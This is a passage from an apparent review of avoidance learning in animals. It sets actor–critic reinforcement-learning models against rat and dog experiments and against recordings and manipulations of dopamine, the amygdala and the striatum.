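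William Schoenfeld and James Dinsmoor replied that the passing of time and the rat's own movements could serve as signals. An actor–critic learner can use elapsed time as a signal if its input includes the time since the last press. Suppose a shock counts as −1, each second of delay multiplies its weight by 0.9, and only the next shock counts. The value is then about −0.15 one second after a press, −0.39 halfway through the interval and −0.9 two seconds before the shock. Pressing again resets the delay to 20 seconds, which produces an error of about +0.03 one second after the last press, +0.27 halfway through the interval and +0.78 two seconds before the shock. The learner should therefore press more as the shock approaches. Many rats do, although they also make many early presses that gain them little.

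In 1966, Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline gave rats shocks at unpredictable times. Every two seconds, a rat had a 0.3 probability of being shocked, which averaged about nine shocks a minute. Pressing a lever lowered the probability to 0.1, or about three shocks a minute, until the next shock, which reset it to 0.3. A shock could still come right after a press, and a rat that didn't press could go for some time without a shock. Seventeen of the eighteen rats learned to press.

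Herrnstein developed a one-factor theory from these results. In his view, a lower rate of shocks is enough to reinforce a response, without fear or escape from a signal, and a warning light only indicates when responding will reduce the shocks. He objected that if a theorist can always suggest another hidden cue, such as the feel of a recent press, no experiment can refute the theory. In the terms of the model, one-factor theory describes an actor without a critic, much like BOXES, the early pole-balancing program.

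An actor–critic learner can also solve Herrnstein and Hineline's task, but it must track whether it has pressed since the last shock. With a discount factor of 0.9 for each two-second step, a rat that never presses again has a value of −3 at the high shock rate and about −1.95 at the low one. A press therefore raises the value by about 1, even though a shock may follow immediately. Without a cue for its last press, the learner would give both conditions the same value, so a press would produce no immediate prediction error. Herrnstein's objection is fair when theorists add such cues after the fact, but a computer model at least has to list its inputs in advance.

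The same task is relevant to the two learning rules Byrnes compared. A learner that predicts only the next shock and doesn't discount for delay should have no reason to press, because a shock always comes eventually and the prediction is −1 whether or not it presses. Rats do press, so they must either add up future shocks or care about how soon the next one comes.

Hineline showed in 1970 that rats can learn to press a lever that delays shocks without reducing their rate. Each 20-second cycle contained exactly one shock, which came after 8 seconds if the rat did nothing and after 18 seconds if it pressed. A discounting critic predicts this learning. With the same discount factor of 0.9 per second, the next shock has a discounted value of about −0.48 if it comes after 8 seconds and −0.17 if it comes after 18. One-factor theory can still explain the result if rats judge the shock rate over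 only the next few seconds, but a rate that gives most weight to the near future is hard to distinguish from a discounted value.

### Testing safety signals

In a 1966 experiment, Robert Rescorla tested whether dogs could learn that a tone predicted the absence of shock. The dogs first learned to avoid shocks by jumping a barrier on Sidman's schedule. In separate sessions, they heard tones and received shocks that they could not avoid. Shocks were as likely with the tone as without it for one group, came only with the tone for a second, and came only at other times for a third. When the dogs returned to the barrier and Rescorla played the tone again, the second group jumped more often and the third group jumped less often.

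A critic would learn the right values from these sessions, lowest for the tone that came with shocks and highest for the tone that came without them. But the simple actor would not change its behaviour, because it never had a chance to jump during a tone and so could not learn to jump more or less in response. The dog's speed did change, so the prediction must affect jumping directly, as a Pavlovian influence on an action the dog already knows.

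Rescorla also found that rats are slow to fear a tone that has signaled safety. In 1969 he gave rats shocks only in the absence of a tone and then began to pair the tone with shock. Learning was especially slow if the earlier shocks had been frequent. This makes sense if the critic adds up the contributions of all the cues present. Suppose the chamber alone has a value of −0.5 and the chamber with the tone has a value of 0. The tone must then contribute +0.5, and later shocks have to cancel this contribution before the tone can predict harm. A critic that stores a separate value for each situation has no such contribution to cancel.

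The account's most direct prediction is that an animal that expects shocks will repeat any action that turns on a safety signal, because the resulting rise in value trains the actor. In another experiment from 1969, Rescorla let dogs avoid shocks by pressing either of two panels, one of which also produced a safety signal. The dogs came to favour that panel, as predicted.

### Why some responses are hard to learn

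Bolles thought that all these theories paid too much attention to reinforcement. As Krypotos and colleagues report, he pointed out that a wild animal may not survive its first encounter with a predator, so it can hardly learn to avoid one by trial and error. In *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970), he argued that danger narrows an animal's behaviour to a few innate defences. The animal quickly learns to avoid harm by using one of these defences, but may never learn a different response.

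Strong evidence shows that animals learn some avoidance responses much faster than others. Rats learn to run out of a dangerous compartment in a handful of trials, but they may need hundreds to learn to press a lever, and some never do. Pigeons readily peck keys for food but have great difficulty learning to peck one to avoid a shock, according to the online textbook chapter *decline of old assumptions*.

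The model can explain some of this. A rat in a shuttle box has to go back and forth between two compartments and has received shocks in both. Crossing therefore produces a smaller rise in value than running to a place that has always been safe, so the rat should learn it more slowly. Rats also rarely press a lever at first, so the critic has few chances to reinforce pressing.

Bolles tested whether rats fail to learn some avoidance responses only because they rarely make them. In a 1969 experiment in a running wheel, some rats could avoid shocks by running, others by turning round, and others by rearing up on their hind legs. Running increased quickly and turning more slowly. Rearing did not increase, even though the rats reared often enough at the start for the experimenter to reinforce it. In the simple model, a successful rear should raise the preference for rearing as much as a successful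 run raises the preference for running.

The model could be changed so that the actor learns at different rates for different actions, or so that a frightened rat's innate reactions override what the actor has learned. Either change would fit Bolles's results, but only by building his theory into the model as an assumption. The model would then no longer explain why running is easy to learn and rearing is hard. It would still help explain how an animal learns which of its available natural defences works.

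An experiment on warning length shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. Berger and Brush found that female rats learned to press a lever to avoid a shock after a 60-second warning. With a 10-second warning they rarely avoided the shock, although they reliably pressed the lever to escape once it had started. Bolles's theory suggests that the warning makes a rat freeze, and that ten seconds is too short for the freezing to wear off. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* gives another explanation, based on a simulated rat. The simulated rat picks one action every 10 seconds, so it has six chances to press during a long warning and only one during a short warning. If it has a 17 per cent chance of pressing at each step, it avoids the shock on about two-thirds of the long warnings but on only 17 per cent of the short ones. Short warnings made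 avoidance much rarer in the simulation but did not abolish it. The real rats avoided very few shocks after short warnings, so freezing may still account for some of the difference.

### Expectancies and changes in the outcome

In Seligman and Johnston's expectancy theory (1973), the rat crosses because it prefers no shock and expects a shock only if it stays. Fear plays a part early in training but does not maintain the response. The theory predicts that if the shock becomes less unpleasant, the rat will immediately care less about avoiding it.

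An actor–critic learner should at first keep avoiding a shock that has been made milder. In the worked example, the trained rat has a preference of +0.75 for crossing and a value of 0 for the light. These are cached values, meaning that the learner has stored the results of its past errors but not the events that caused them. Suppose the experimenter makes the shock much milder and lets the rat feel it somewhere else. Neither number refers to the shock, so neither can change, and the rat should cross as often as before when the light next comes on. Its preferences could adjust only if it sometimes stayed in the box and received the milder shock there.

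In a revaluation test, researchers change how bad the outcome is after training, while the animal is not performing the avoidance response. They then test the animal without shocks, so that it cannot learn anything new about the response from its consequences. Any immediate change in avoidance must come from the animal combining its knowledge of what the response prevents with its knowledge of how bad that outcome now is.

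Fernando and colleagues ran such a test in 2014, in the experiment with pain-dulling drugs that Lloyd and Dayan cite. Their rats had learned to press a lever to avoid unsignalled shocks, and the experimenters removed the lever before giving the drugs and shocks together. When the experimenters later returned the lever, without drugs or shocks, these rats pressed it less than rats that had received the drugs and shocks separately. Hendersen and Graham found something similar in 1979 with rats that had learned to avoid a blast of heat. Rats that had since felt the same heat in a cold place, where warmth is welcome, stopped avoiding it sooner.

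The prediction of harm can also change in this way. In 1974 Rescorla taught rats to fear a cue by pairing it with a weak shock, then gave them stronger shocks without the cue. Afterwards the rats feared the cue more. A simple critic would have kept the cue's old value, because nothing had followed the cue in the meantime. So even when a rat's fear trains its actor, the fear may depend on a memory of the particular outcome and how bad that outcome now is.

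These experiments show that rats can use knowledge of the outcome to guide avoidance, which a pure actor–critic account can't explain. They don't rule out a trained actor as well. Fernando's rats pressed less but did not stop, and a mixture of planning and stored tendencies would produce this partial decline. A further test would be to repeat the revaluation after short and long training. If practice turns planned avoidance into habit, the effect should be smaller after long training.

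### Blocking the response

In response prevention, or flooding, the experimenter keeps the animal with the warning signal and blocks the avoidance response. The simple model makes the odd prediction that if a rat has already avoided many times, an hour behind a closed door without a shock won't change how often it crosses once the door opens. The rat has practically no fear of the light left to lose, so the wait produces no error. Blocking the response earlier should remove the fear more completely than the tendency to avoid, as the worked example showed.

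Animals can give up an avoidance response sooner if they are first prevented from making it. Morrie Baum taught rats to jump from an electrified floor to a ledge, then removed the ledge for a few minutes with the shock off. When he put it back, these rats stopped jumping much sooner than rats whose ledge had not been removed. Solomon's group tried a similar method with dogs. They put a sheet of glass above the barrier, and this led some of the dogs to stop jumping.

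One of Baum's results, reported in 1968, does favour the model. Blocking worked less well in rats that had practised the avoidance response for longer. Longer practice leaves less fear, so in the model the blocked rat has less error to learn from. But a planning rat might also need more evidence before giving up a belief that had long served it well.

Coulter, Riccio and Page looked at fear and avoidance separately in 1969. After blocking, their rats gave up the avoidance response sooner but still showed signs of fear. The model predicts the reverse, that the fear goes and the tendency to avoid remains.

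Expectancy theory easily explains why blocking reduces jumping, since the rat sees that it can stay without getting a shock. To explain why the rat is still afraid, the theory must assume that fear fades separately and more slowly. Alternatively, the confined rat may learn another response to the signal, such as crouching, that competes with jumping. In the actor–critic model, crouching could gain strength only while the signal still predicted some harm, so this explanation requires some fear to remain after training. The rats in the 1963 experiment were still somewhat afraid after 27 successful avoidances in a row.

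### Simulations of individual differences in rats

All the predictions so far come from the simplest equations. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* compared a fuller actor–critic model with the behaviour of two strains of rat. One was Sprague-Dawley, a common laboratory strain. The other was Wistar Kyoto, an unusually withdrawn and stress-sensitive strain that researchers use to study proneness to anxiety. Wistar Kyoto rats learn to avoid shocks by pressing a lever more quickly than Sprague-Dawley rats do, and they take longer to stop pressing once the shocks have ended.

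The rats in these experiments hear a tone for 60 seconds before a series of shocks begins. Pressing the lever during the tone cancels the shocks, and pressing it later ends them. Three safe minutes follow, with a flashing light. In the simulation each step stands for 10 seconds, and the actor chooses among 100 actions, of which one is the lever press. A press costs −0.2 for the effort. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* later used the same model to compare male and female Sprague-Dawley rats. The modellers represented the differences between rats with these settings:

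| Simulated rat | Critic's learning rate | Exploration | Tendency to repeat recent actions | Reward for a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprague-Dawley, male | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −4 |
| Wistar Kyoto, male | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0 | −4 |
| Sprague-Dawley, female | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −8 |

The exploration setting has a large effect because the lever press competes with 99 other actions. If the press has a strength of 1 and every other action has a strength of 0, the actor presses on about 3 per cent of steps with exploration at 1.0 and about 36 per cent with it at 0.25. A Wistar Kyoto rat could avoid much more after learning the same amount, just because it tries fewer alternatives.

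The actor also learns differently in the fuller model. An error of zero leaves the actor's preference unchanged in the worked example, but in the simulations each press moves the preference for pressing a small step towards the current error. If the error stays at zero, the preference shrinks, halving after about 140 presses at the learning rate the modellers chose. The penalty for pressing makes it shrink faster. Avoidance therefore fades in these simulations, but it lasts longer in the simulated Wistar Kyoto rats because their slow critic keeps predicting harm after the shocks have stopped.

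The simulations' explanation is closer to Mowrer's theory than to Maia's defence of it, because avoidance in the simulations persists as long as some fear remains to reinforce it. In Maia's version, avoidance persists because the actor no longer depends on the fear. Both are actor–critic models, so persistent avoidance alone cannot confirm or refute the general idea. An experimenter would have to measure fear of the signal while the shocks are off and check whether the rats that keep pressing are the ones still afraid.

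The first modelling study was mainly about warm-up, a pattern in which rats avoid less at the start of a session than they did at the end of the one before, then recover within a few trials. Sprague-Dawley rats show this pattern, but Wistar Kyoto rats don't. Ordinary forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the dip in avoidance appears after breaks as short as 30 minutes. The dip also appears when the rats live in the experimental chamber, so a change of surroundings cannot explain it. A need for a few shocks to rouse the rats cannot explain it either, because warm-up still occurs in sessions without any shocks.

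In the model, warm-up comes from the tendency to repeat recent actions. A press leaves a trace that makes another press more likely, and the trace fades by 5 per cent at each step. About 40 per cent of the trace remains after a three-minute gap between trials, but almost none remains after 30 minutes away from the task. The first trial of a new session therefore lacks the boost that later trials get. The simulated Wistar Kyoto rats lack this tendency, so their later trials get no such boost.

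The modellers used this to predict that each strain would show the same pattern with 24 hours between sessions as with the usual 48. They tested eight male rats of each strain in twelve daily sessions of twenty trials. The Wistar Kyoto rats again learned faster and avoided more, and only the Sprague-Dawley rats showed warm-up. The prediction was correct but not very risky, since researchers had already seen warm-up in other rats after much shorter breaks. Two other predictions would test the model harder. Wistar Kyoto rats should show no warm-up even after a month's break, and they should learn faster and avoid more with breaks of an hour or less than with breaks of six hours or more.

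The second study examined why losing the flashing light made female rats, but not males, stop avoiding sooner. In the original experiment, half of the rats had trained with the light, and none saw it once the shocks had stopped. In the simulations, a light that first appeared after the shocks had ended did not make avoidance fade sooner, which counted against the explanation that rats take any noticeable change as a sign that the rules are different. If the rats had instead learned to treat the light as a warning that the next tone would bring a shock, the critic should have given it a negative weight, like the tone's, but it gave the light a positive one. The modellers concluded that the light had become a reinforcer and that avoidance faded faster when presses no longer produced it.

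No reward in this simulation is positive, but the light can still gain a positive weight because the critic adds up the weights of its cues. The light's weight offsets the negative weight of the chamber, as the tone's does in the explanation of Rescorla's results. The critic's weight for the warning tone follows the pattern of the 1963 experiment, falling early in training and moving back towards 0 as the rat avoids more. Training with the safety light also made the warning tone's weight less negative, especially in the simulated females. This resembles Starr and Mineka's finding that an extra cue after the response reduced fear of the warning signal, although the modellers had not set out to reproduce it.

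The simulation fits the rat data imperfectly. The safety light made simulated males learn faster, which it had not reliably done in real rats. Neither of the two settings could reproduce the sex difference alone. With only a larger penalty for shocks, simulated females learned faster than males, as real females do, but losing the light affected both sexes the same way. With only a slower critic, losing the light had the right effect, but the females did not learn faster than the males.

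The larger penalty also conflicts with an experiment on real shocks. The modellers doubled the penalty from −4 to −8, which made the simulated rats learn faster, and justified this by citing evidence that females are more sensitive to shock. But doubling the current from 1 to 2 milliamps did not make male Sprague-Dawley or male Wistar Kyoto rats learn significantly faster. Female rats may well feel the same shock more strongly, but the results in males give little reason to think that this is why females learn faster.

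## Recordings and interventions in animal brains

If an animal's brain contains an actor and a critic, some measurable signal in it should behave like the TD error. In the shuttle box, the signal should dip when the light comes on and rise when the rat crosses. The first shock is unexpected and should also cause a dip, but once the rat has learned that the light predicts shock, most of the dip should come at the light. Likewise, a rise that first comes with safety should move to the earliest event that predicts safety.

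The main candidate for this signal is dopamine, a chemical messenger that midbrain neurons release in short bursts. Many of these neurons release it in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Lloyd and Dayan place the critic in the lower, ventral part of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and, more tentatively, the actor in the upper, dorsal part. They find substantial evidence that dopamine bursts resemble a TD error when animals learn about rewards. Avoidance is a harder test of this idea because the best possible outcome is that nothing happens.

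### Dopamine at the warning and at safety

Older studies sampled fluid from the brain over several minutes, which is too slow to separate the response to a brief warning from the response to what follows. In 2012 Erik Oleson and colleagues recorded from the core of the nucleus accumbens in rats using fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, in which a fine carbon electrode detects changes in dopamine within a fraction of a second. A light came on two seconds before a series of foot shocks, and a lever slid into the chamber. Pressing the lever within those two seconds prevented the shocks, and pressing it later ended them. Either press started a tone that marked 20 seconds of safety.

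The rats avoided about half of the shocks at this stage, so the researchers could compare successes with failures. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance*, a review by two of the researchers, reports that dopamine rose at the light when a rat went on to avoid the shock and fell when the rat failed to avoid it. On the failed trials, the rats hesitated at the light, apparently freezing. Dopamine also fell at a sound that predicted a shock the rats could not escape. It rose at the safety tone, and the rise looked the same whether the rat had avoided the shocks or only escaped them.

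The falls and the rise at the safety tone fit the predictions. The rise at the light is less expected, since the light warns of shock. A TD error can produce it if the critic's input includes whether the rat is about to press. Suppose a rat that avoids half of its shocks waits for the next trial with an expectation of −0.5. If the light comes on and the rat is ready to press, the value rises to 0 and the error is +0.5. If the rat freezes, the value falls to −1 and the error is −0.5. But a rat that is sure at the light that it will press already expects to avoid the shock, so the safety tone should raise dopamine less after an avoidance than after an escape, and Oleson's group found no such difference.

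Their review proposes that the light first signals danger and then, with practice, becomes the earliest signal of safety. If so, the rise should move from the tone to the light as training goes on. If the rise stayed at the tone, that would suggest that the tone only confirms that the shock is off. Testing this requires recording from the same rats throughout training, whereas Oleson's group recorded at only one stage.

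In Oleson's task the lever was available as soon as the light came on, so the rise in dopamine could also have reflected the start of a movement. In *Phasic dopamine release in the rat nucleus accumbens predicts approach and avoidance*, Gentry, Lee and Roesch (2016) separated the cue from the movement by playing ten rats one of three sounds five seconds before the lever appeared. Pressing the lever brought a sugar pellet after one sound, prevented a shock after another, and did nothing after the third. On trials when the rats pressed, dopamine in the accumbens core was higher during the food and shock sounds than during the neutral one. When the lever appeared, dopamine was no higher on shock trials than on neutral trials, so the rise went with the sound rather than the movement.

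This result is hard to explain with a single TD error. At best, the shock sound is followed by nothing, as the neutral sound always is. The shock sound therefore can't have a higher value than the neutral sound, even when the rat is certain to press. A TD error should be no larger at the shock sound than at the neutral sound, but the dopamine signal was larger at the shock sound.

Gentry and colleagues did not find a rise when the shock did not come. Their task had no tone to mark safety, and such a tone may be what produces the rise. The rats had also trained for more than 30 sessions, so the whole response might have moved to the earlier sound, although it had not done so on food trials. The hungry rats may also have learned that the shock sound meant no food was coming, so that disappointment cancelled the relief.

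The same experiment also complicates the link between dopamine and success. In nine of the 18 sessions, the good ones, the rats pressed reliably and were shocked on only about one in seven shock trials. In the nine poor sessions they froze more and were shocked on more than half of those trials. Dopamine levels differed between the three sounds in the good sessions but were high for all three in the poor sessions. The higher dopamine was at the shock sound in the poor sessions, the less the rats pressed, which is the opposite of what Oleson's group had found. Only one rat had both kinds of session, so the contrast may reflect differences between rats rather than between good and bad days.

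Lloyd and Dayan modelled this experiment in 2019, and needed Pavlovian reactions to explain poor avoiders. In *Reframing dopamine* (2023), they modelled it again and suggested that an animal can change the reference point against which it judges a threat. An even chance of a shock is worth −0.5 compared with safety, but +0.5 compared with a certain shock. A positive prospect encourages vigorous approach and a negative one encourages freezing, so a rat that uses the certain shock as its reference point will find it easier to press. The model matched the rats' behaviour and some features of their dopamine responses. It also makes dopamine a less direct measure of error, since the same situation can produce a rise or a dip depending on the animal's reference point. The idea is hard to refute without independent evidence of which reference point the animal is using.

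### Recordings that show a dip instead

More recent recordings use fibre photometry. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it, and measure the glow through an optical fibre. Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, used this method in the accumbens core of nine rats. A tone sounded for 29 seconds before the shocks began, and for the last ten seconds the rats had a lever they could press to prevent the shocks. Dopamine dipped when the tone started, when the lever appeared and when a shock began. It did not clearly rise when a press prevented the shock. Dopamine did rise before the same rats pressed other levers for food or for time with another rat.

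The simple model predicts the dip at the tone. The dip at the lever is harder to explain, because the lever always appeared 19 seconds after the tone began and should have been predictable. But rats judge such intervals imprecisely, so some prediction error could remain. The lack of a rise at the press is also ambiguous, because a rat that expects its press to work has little prediction error left when it does.

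Chow and colleagues combined avoidance and escape trials when they analysed the response to the tone, which might have hidden a difference like the one Oleson's group found. But the signal dipped by more than one standard deviation of the background noise on about 89 per cent of trials, so it seems unlikely that many trials had a rise and no dip. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2025 photometry study by Lopez and colleagues, in which accumbens dopamine fell at the warning as mice avoided shocks in a shuttle box.

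It is unclear why the results differ. Chow and colleagues point out that their shocks were milder than those in the earlier rat studies (0.18 to 0.28 milliamps, compared with 0.42 to 0.56) and that their rats had also learned to work for food and company. The second explanation is weaker, because Gentry's rats worked for food in the same sessions and their dopamine still rose. The time available to act may also matter. Oleson's rats could press the lever as soon as the light came on, Gentry's had to wait five seconds, and Chow's had to wait 19. A warning may be a sign of possible safety when the rat can act immediately, but mainly a sign of danger when it has to wait a long time. An experiment could test this by varying only the delay before the lever appears.

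### Removing dopamine and blocking its receptors

Recordings show when dopamine changes, but not whether the change affects behavior. After experimenters destroy rats' midbrain dopamine neurons with a toxin, the rats fail to learn to avoid a shock. L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, reverses this deficit. The rats can still escape a shock once it starts, so they are not simply paralyzed. They may still be sluggish, however, and a painful shock may get them moving when a warning light does not.

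In 2011 Martin Darvas and colleagues restored dopamine to chosen brain regions in mice that otherwise lacked it. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* reports that the mice needed dopamine in both the striatum and the amygdala to learn avoidance, but only in the striatum to keep avoiding. The amygdala is essential for learned fear, so this suggests that dopamine there helps an animal learn to predict harm, while dopamine in the striatum helps it use the prediction. The results don't distinguish the critic from the actor, because both are proposed to be in the striatum.

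Drugs that block D2 dopamine receptors seem to separate learning to fear from learning to avoid. Animals given such a drug still learn to fear a warning signal but do not learn to avoid the shock, as expected from the model by Moutoussis and colleagues. In a standard model of the dorsal striatum, one set of neurons promotes an action and another, which carries D2 receptors, suppresses it. Dopamine normally reduces activity in the second set, so blocking D2 receptors should favour suppression and make a new response harder to learn.

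Several findings complicate this explanation. Lloyd and Dayan ask why blocking D2 receptors should disturb learning more in the dorsal striatum than in the ventral striatum, which also has them. They also cite an experiment in which researchers injected a D2 blocker after avoidance training. Injections into the shell of the nucleus accumbens, the region around its core, suppressed avoidance almost immediately, but injections into the outer dorsal striatum did not. A trained actor should keep acting without further errors, so an immediate loss suggests that the drug disturbs how animals perform avoidance as well as how they learn it. D2 blockers may do this partly by making animals freeze more, although researchers disagree about how important freezing is.

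Learned fear also depends on dopamine. Mice that lack another type of receptor, D1, in the striatum are very poor at learning to fear a place where they received shocks. Mice whose dopamine neurons cannot fire normal bursts also learn fear poorly and become generally anxious, apparently because they can't learn which cues predict harm. So although the D2 results show that an animal can predict a shock without being able to avoid it, they don't show that dopamine trains only the actor.

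### Adding dopamine at a chosen moment

A more direct test is to create an artificial error. With optogenetics, researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then use light to activate them at a particular moment. *A Transient Dopamine Signal Represents Avoidance Value and Causally Influences the Demand* (2018) reports such a test in rats that tended to avoid less at the start of each session, similar to the warm-up pattern in Sprague-Dawley rats. Activating dopamine neurons at the moment of a successful avoidance made this early drop smaller. Activating them at the warning had no reliable effect, and light made no difference in rats without light-sensitive neurons.

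An actor–critic model would predict this timing, but the evidence is not strong. The improvement only narrowly reached statistical significance, and stimulation at the warning can also help. In another experiment, which Chow and colleagues describe, rats that were avoiding about half of their shocks avoided more when their dopamine neurons were activated during the warning. A burst at the warning comes before the press, so its immediate effect is more likely to be on the rat's readiness to act than on what it has learned about acting, though dopamine could well affect both.

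A 2026 experiment tested the opposite kind of error. In punishment, an animal learns to stop doing something because harm follows, and in the model a negative error at the shock weakens the action. If dopamine dips carry that error, raising dopamine should interfere with this learning. *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning causes enduring punishment* describes rats that could press two levers, one of which sometimes shocked them. In five of the rats, a drug activated dopamine neurons during the first punishment sessions. On later days without the drug, these rats pressed the punished lever more than untreated rats did and received many more shocks, but they pressed the safe lever at the normal rate.

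This fits the idea that the treatment kept the negative error from reaching the actor. But the treated rats also pressed both levers much less while the drug was active, so they had fewer chances to learn which one was dangerous. To rule out this explanation, experimenters would have to give treated and untreated rats the same number of shocks during the first sessions.

### The amygdala and long practice

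Mowrer's theory and the actor–critic model differ on whether a trained animal still needs fear to keep avoiding harm. Researchers can test this by damaging the amygdala after the animal has learned to avoid. The central part of the amygdala drives reactions such as freezing, while the basolateral part is important for learning what a cue predicts.

According to *Contribution of Emotional and Motivational Neurocircuitry to Cue-Signaled Active Avoidance Learning*, damage to the central amygdala prevented animals from learning one avoidance response but did not affect a response they already knew. In another experiment, the damage helped animals that were still failing to avoid after three days of training, but made no difference to good avoiders. Badarnee, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, link this improvement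 to freezing, which had been excessive in the poor avoiders until the damage freed them to act. The poor avoiders had apparently learned what to do, but freezing, a Pavlovian reaction, stopped them from doing it.

The central amygdala can also help an animal avoid harm. As described in the previous section, dogs jumped more often when they heard a tone that Rescorla had paired with shocks. Kim, Farb and colleagues (2022), in *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, found that rats need this region for a similar tone to increase their avoidance. The same region can therefore turn a prediction of harm into either freezing or more vigorous avoidance, perhaps depending on how well the animal knows the avoidance response.

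The basolateral amygdala is a better place to look for the prediction itself. Moderately trained animals still need it to avoid harm, which is a problem for the simple actor-critic model. In that model, destroying the critic after a few successful crossings should stop the actor from learning more but leave its existing preference for crossing intact. The loss of avoidance fits better with planning, or with fear that continues to drive the response.

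Badarnee and colleagues cite studies suggesting that avoidance can become independent of the amygdala after much longer training. Control also appears to move within the dorsal striatum, from an inner region that supports planned actions to an outer region that supports habits. Badarnee and colleagues also report a recent version of the revaluation test proposed in the previous section, which compares short and long training. Making a safety signal less valuable reduced avoidance in a shuttle box after moderate training but not after extended training. Although the experiment changed the value of the safety signal rather than that of the shock, the result still points to habit.

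In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, some rats had eight days of training in avoiding a shock by stepping onto a platform. The experimenters then turned the shock off and blocked access to the platform. Some of these rats kept avoiding afterwards. They had more activity in the nucleus accumbens and part of the prefrontal cortex than rats that stopped, but activity in the basolateral amygdala did not differ. This suggests that avoidance can persist after blocking without unusually strong fear, though the extra activity may be a result of the persistent avoidance rather than its cause.

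### One critic or several

In the account so far, a single error trains everything, with positive and negative values on one scale. Dopamine seems poorly suited to carrying negative errors. Dopamine neurons usually fire one to five times a second, and their rate can rise to 20 or more but cannot fall below zero. That leaves little room for the rate to signal a large negative error, although a longer pause could carry some of the information.

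An actor that received only part of each negative error but all of each positive one would learn to enter danger and leave again. Suppose the dip at the light conveys an error of only −0.25 instead of −0.75, while the rise on leaving conveys the full +0.75. A rat would then gain 0.5 from each round trip, like the simulated cyclist who earned a bonus by riding in circles. Lloyd and Dayan likewise argue that the total error at the start of a threat must be negative, or animals would come to seek danger out.

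Their solution is an opponent process. Dopamine carries positive information, including the chance of reaching safety, while a second chemical messenger, which may be serotonin, carries negative information. This would explain why dopamine can rise at a threat without making the threat attractive. But serotonin's role is still mainly a proposal, and avoidance experiments have yet to measure both signals convincingly. Chow's group recorded serotonin alongside dopamine but withheld the results because the measurements needed more validation.

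Two signals could be the positive and negative halves of one error, which the brain adds together before learning from it, or they could come from two separate critics. Separate critics would store separate predictions of reward and harm, so an animal could revise one without changing the other. Engineers sometimes build artificial agents with separate critics. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, note that researchers have reported prediction errors for several reward and punishment signals in different brain regions, which would fit either arrangement.

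The best evidence for separate learning comes from the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. William Menegas and colleagues reported in 2018 that dopamine there increased when mice encountered something new or intense, such as an unfamiliar object or a strong puff of air, but did not follow the value of rewards. Mice avoided options that triggered artificial dopamine release in this region. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply it, the mice still backed away from a threat at first but did not keep avoiding it. The signal therefore seems to reinforce avoidance rather than trigger the first retreat.

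A rise in dopamine in one part of the striatum thus makes an animal repeat an action, while a rise in another part makes it stay away from something. A single error signal sent throughout the brain can't produce both effects. Menegas and colleagues proposed two axes of learning, one for value and one for external threat. But new objects aren't always harmful, so a signal that responds to any new object is a crude predictor of pain. It may still make an inexperienced animal cautious before a more accurate critic has learned anything.

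Other dopamine neurons also differ in their responses to shock, depending on which brain region they supply. In one study that Lloyd and Dayan review, a shock briefly silenced the neurons that supply the inner dorsal striatum and excited those that supply the outer part. During a cue that predicts shock, dopamine has fallen in the accumbens core and risen in the shell around it. *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* (Zafiri and Duvarci, 2022) describes distinct dopamine circuits that contribute to learning about harm.

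Differences among dopamine neurons begin with their inputs. *Presynaptic Mu Opioid Receptors Suppress the Functional Connectivity of Ventral Tegmental Area* examined connections to one group of dopamine neurons from the hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger, defence and other basic drives. Activating these connections excited about 40 per cent of the neurons and inhibited a similar share, with almost no overlap. The group's average activity could therefore stay level while the two subsets changed in opposite directions.

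A separate prediction of harm may come from further upstream. The lateral habenula, a small structure near the centre of the brain, influences both dopamine and serotonin. In *A hypothalamus-habenula circuit controls aversion*, Lazaridis, Tzortzi and colleagues (2019) identified neurons that run from the hypothalamus to the habenula and encode negative value. This pathway could supply a second critic, or it could carry information about bad outcomes to a single critic. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to test whether silencing the pathway stops animals from updating their predictions of harm but leaves their predictions of reward unchanged.

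The PVLV model, short for "primary value, learned value", replaces the single critic with two systems. In the version that *Timing and expectation of reward* describes, one system handles the reward itself and the other handles the cues that come to predict it. Each has one part that excites dopamine neurons and one that inhibits them. The amygdala drives the dopamine burst at a cue, and the nucleus accumbens learns to cancel the burst that an expected reward would otherwise cause. In the usual TD account, by contrast, the burst moves to the cue because a single prediction spreads backwards through time.

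In 2020 Jessica Mollick and colleagues added pathways for aversive outcomes to the PVLV model. These mostly mirror the reward pathways but differ in some respects, which helps the model reproduce results that are hard to explain with a single scale of value. Because evidence for and against each outcome is kept in separate pathways, a learned fear can also persist after later learning that the cue is safe. The drawback is that each added part gives the model another way to fit the data. Its more distinctive predictions are that losing the amygdala should affect responses to cues, while losing the accumbens should affect the cancelling of expected outcomes.

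### Departures from a TD error

Separate critics could each still learn from a TD error, but some results raise doubts about whether dopamine in the accumbens carries such an error for harm. Goedhoop, van den Boom and colleagues (2022), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value*, exposed rats to unpleasant white noise. Dopamine in the accumbens core declined throughout the noise and recovered slowly afterwards. A cue for the noise also produced a decline, but the response moved only partly from the noise to the cue. The size of the response did not depend on how unpleasant the noise was or how likely it was to follow the cue.

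A TD error should depend on all of these. If a noise worth −1 follows a cue half the time, the cue's value should become −0.5, and the noise should then produce an error of −0.5. If the noise always follows, the whole error should occur at the cue and none at the noise. White noise is milder than a shock, and the rats could do nothing to prevent it, so the result may not extend to avoidance. But the result undermines the assumption that a dip in dopamine at a warning measures how much harm the animal expects.

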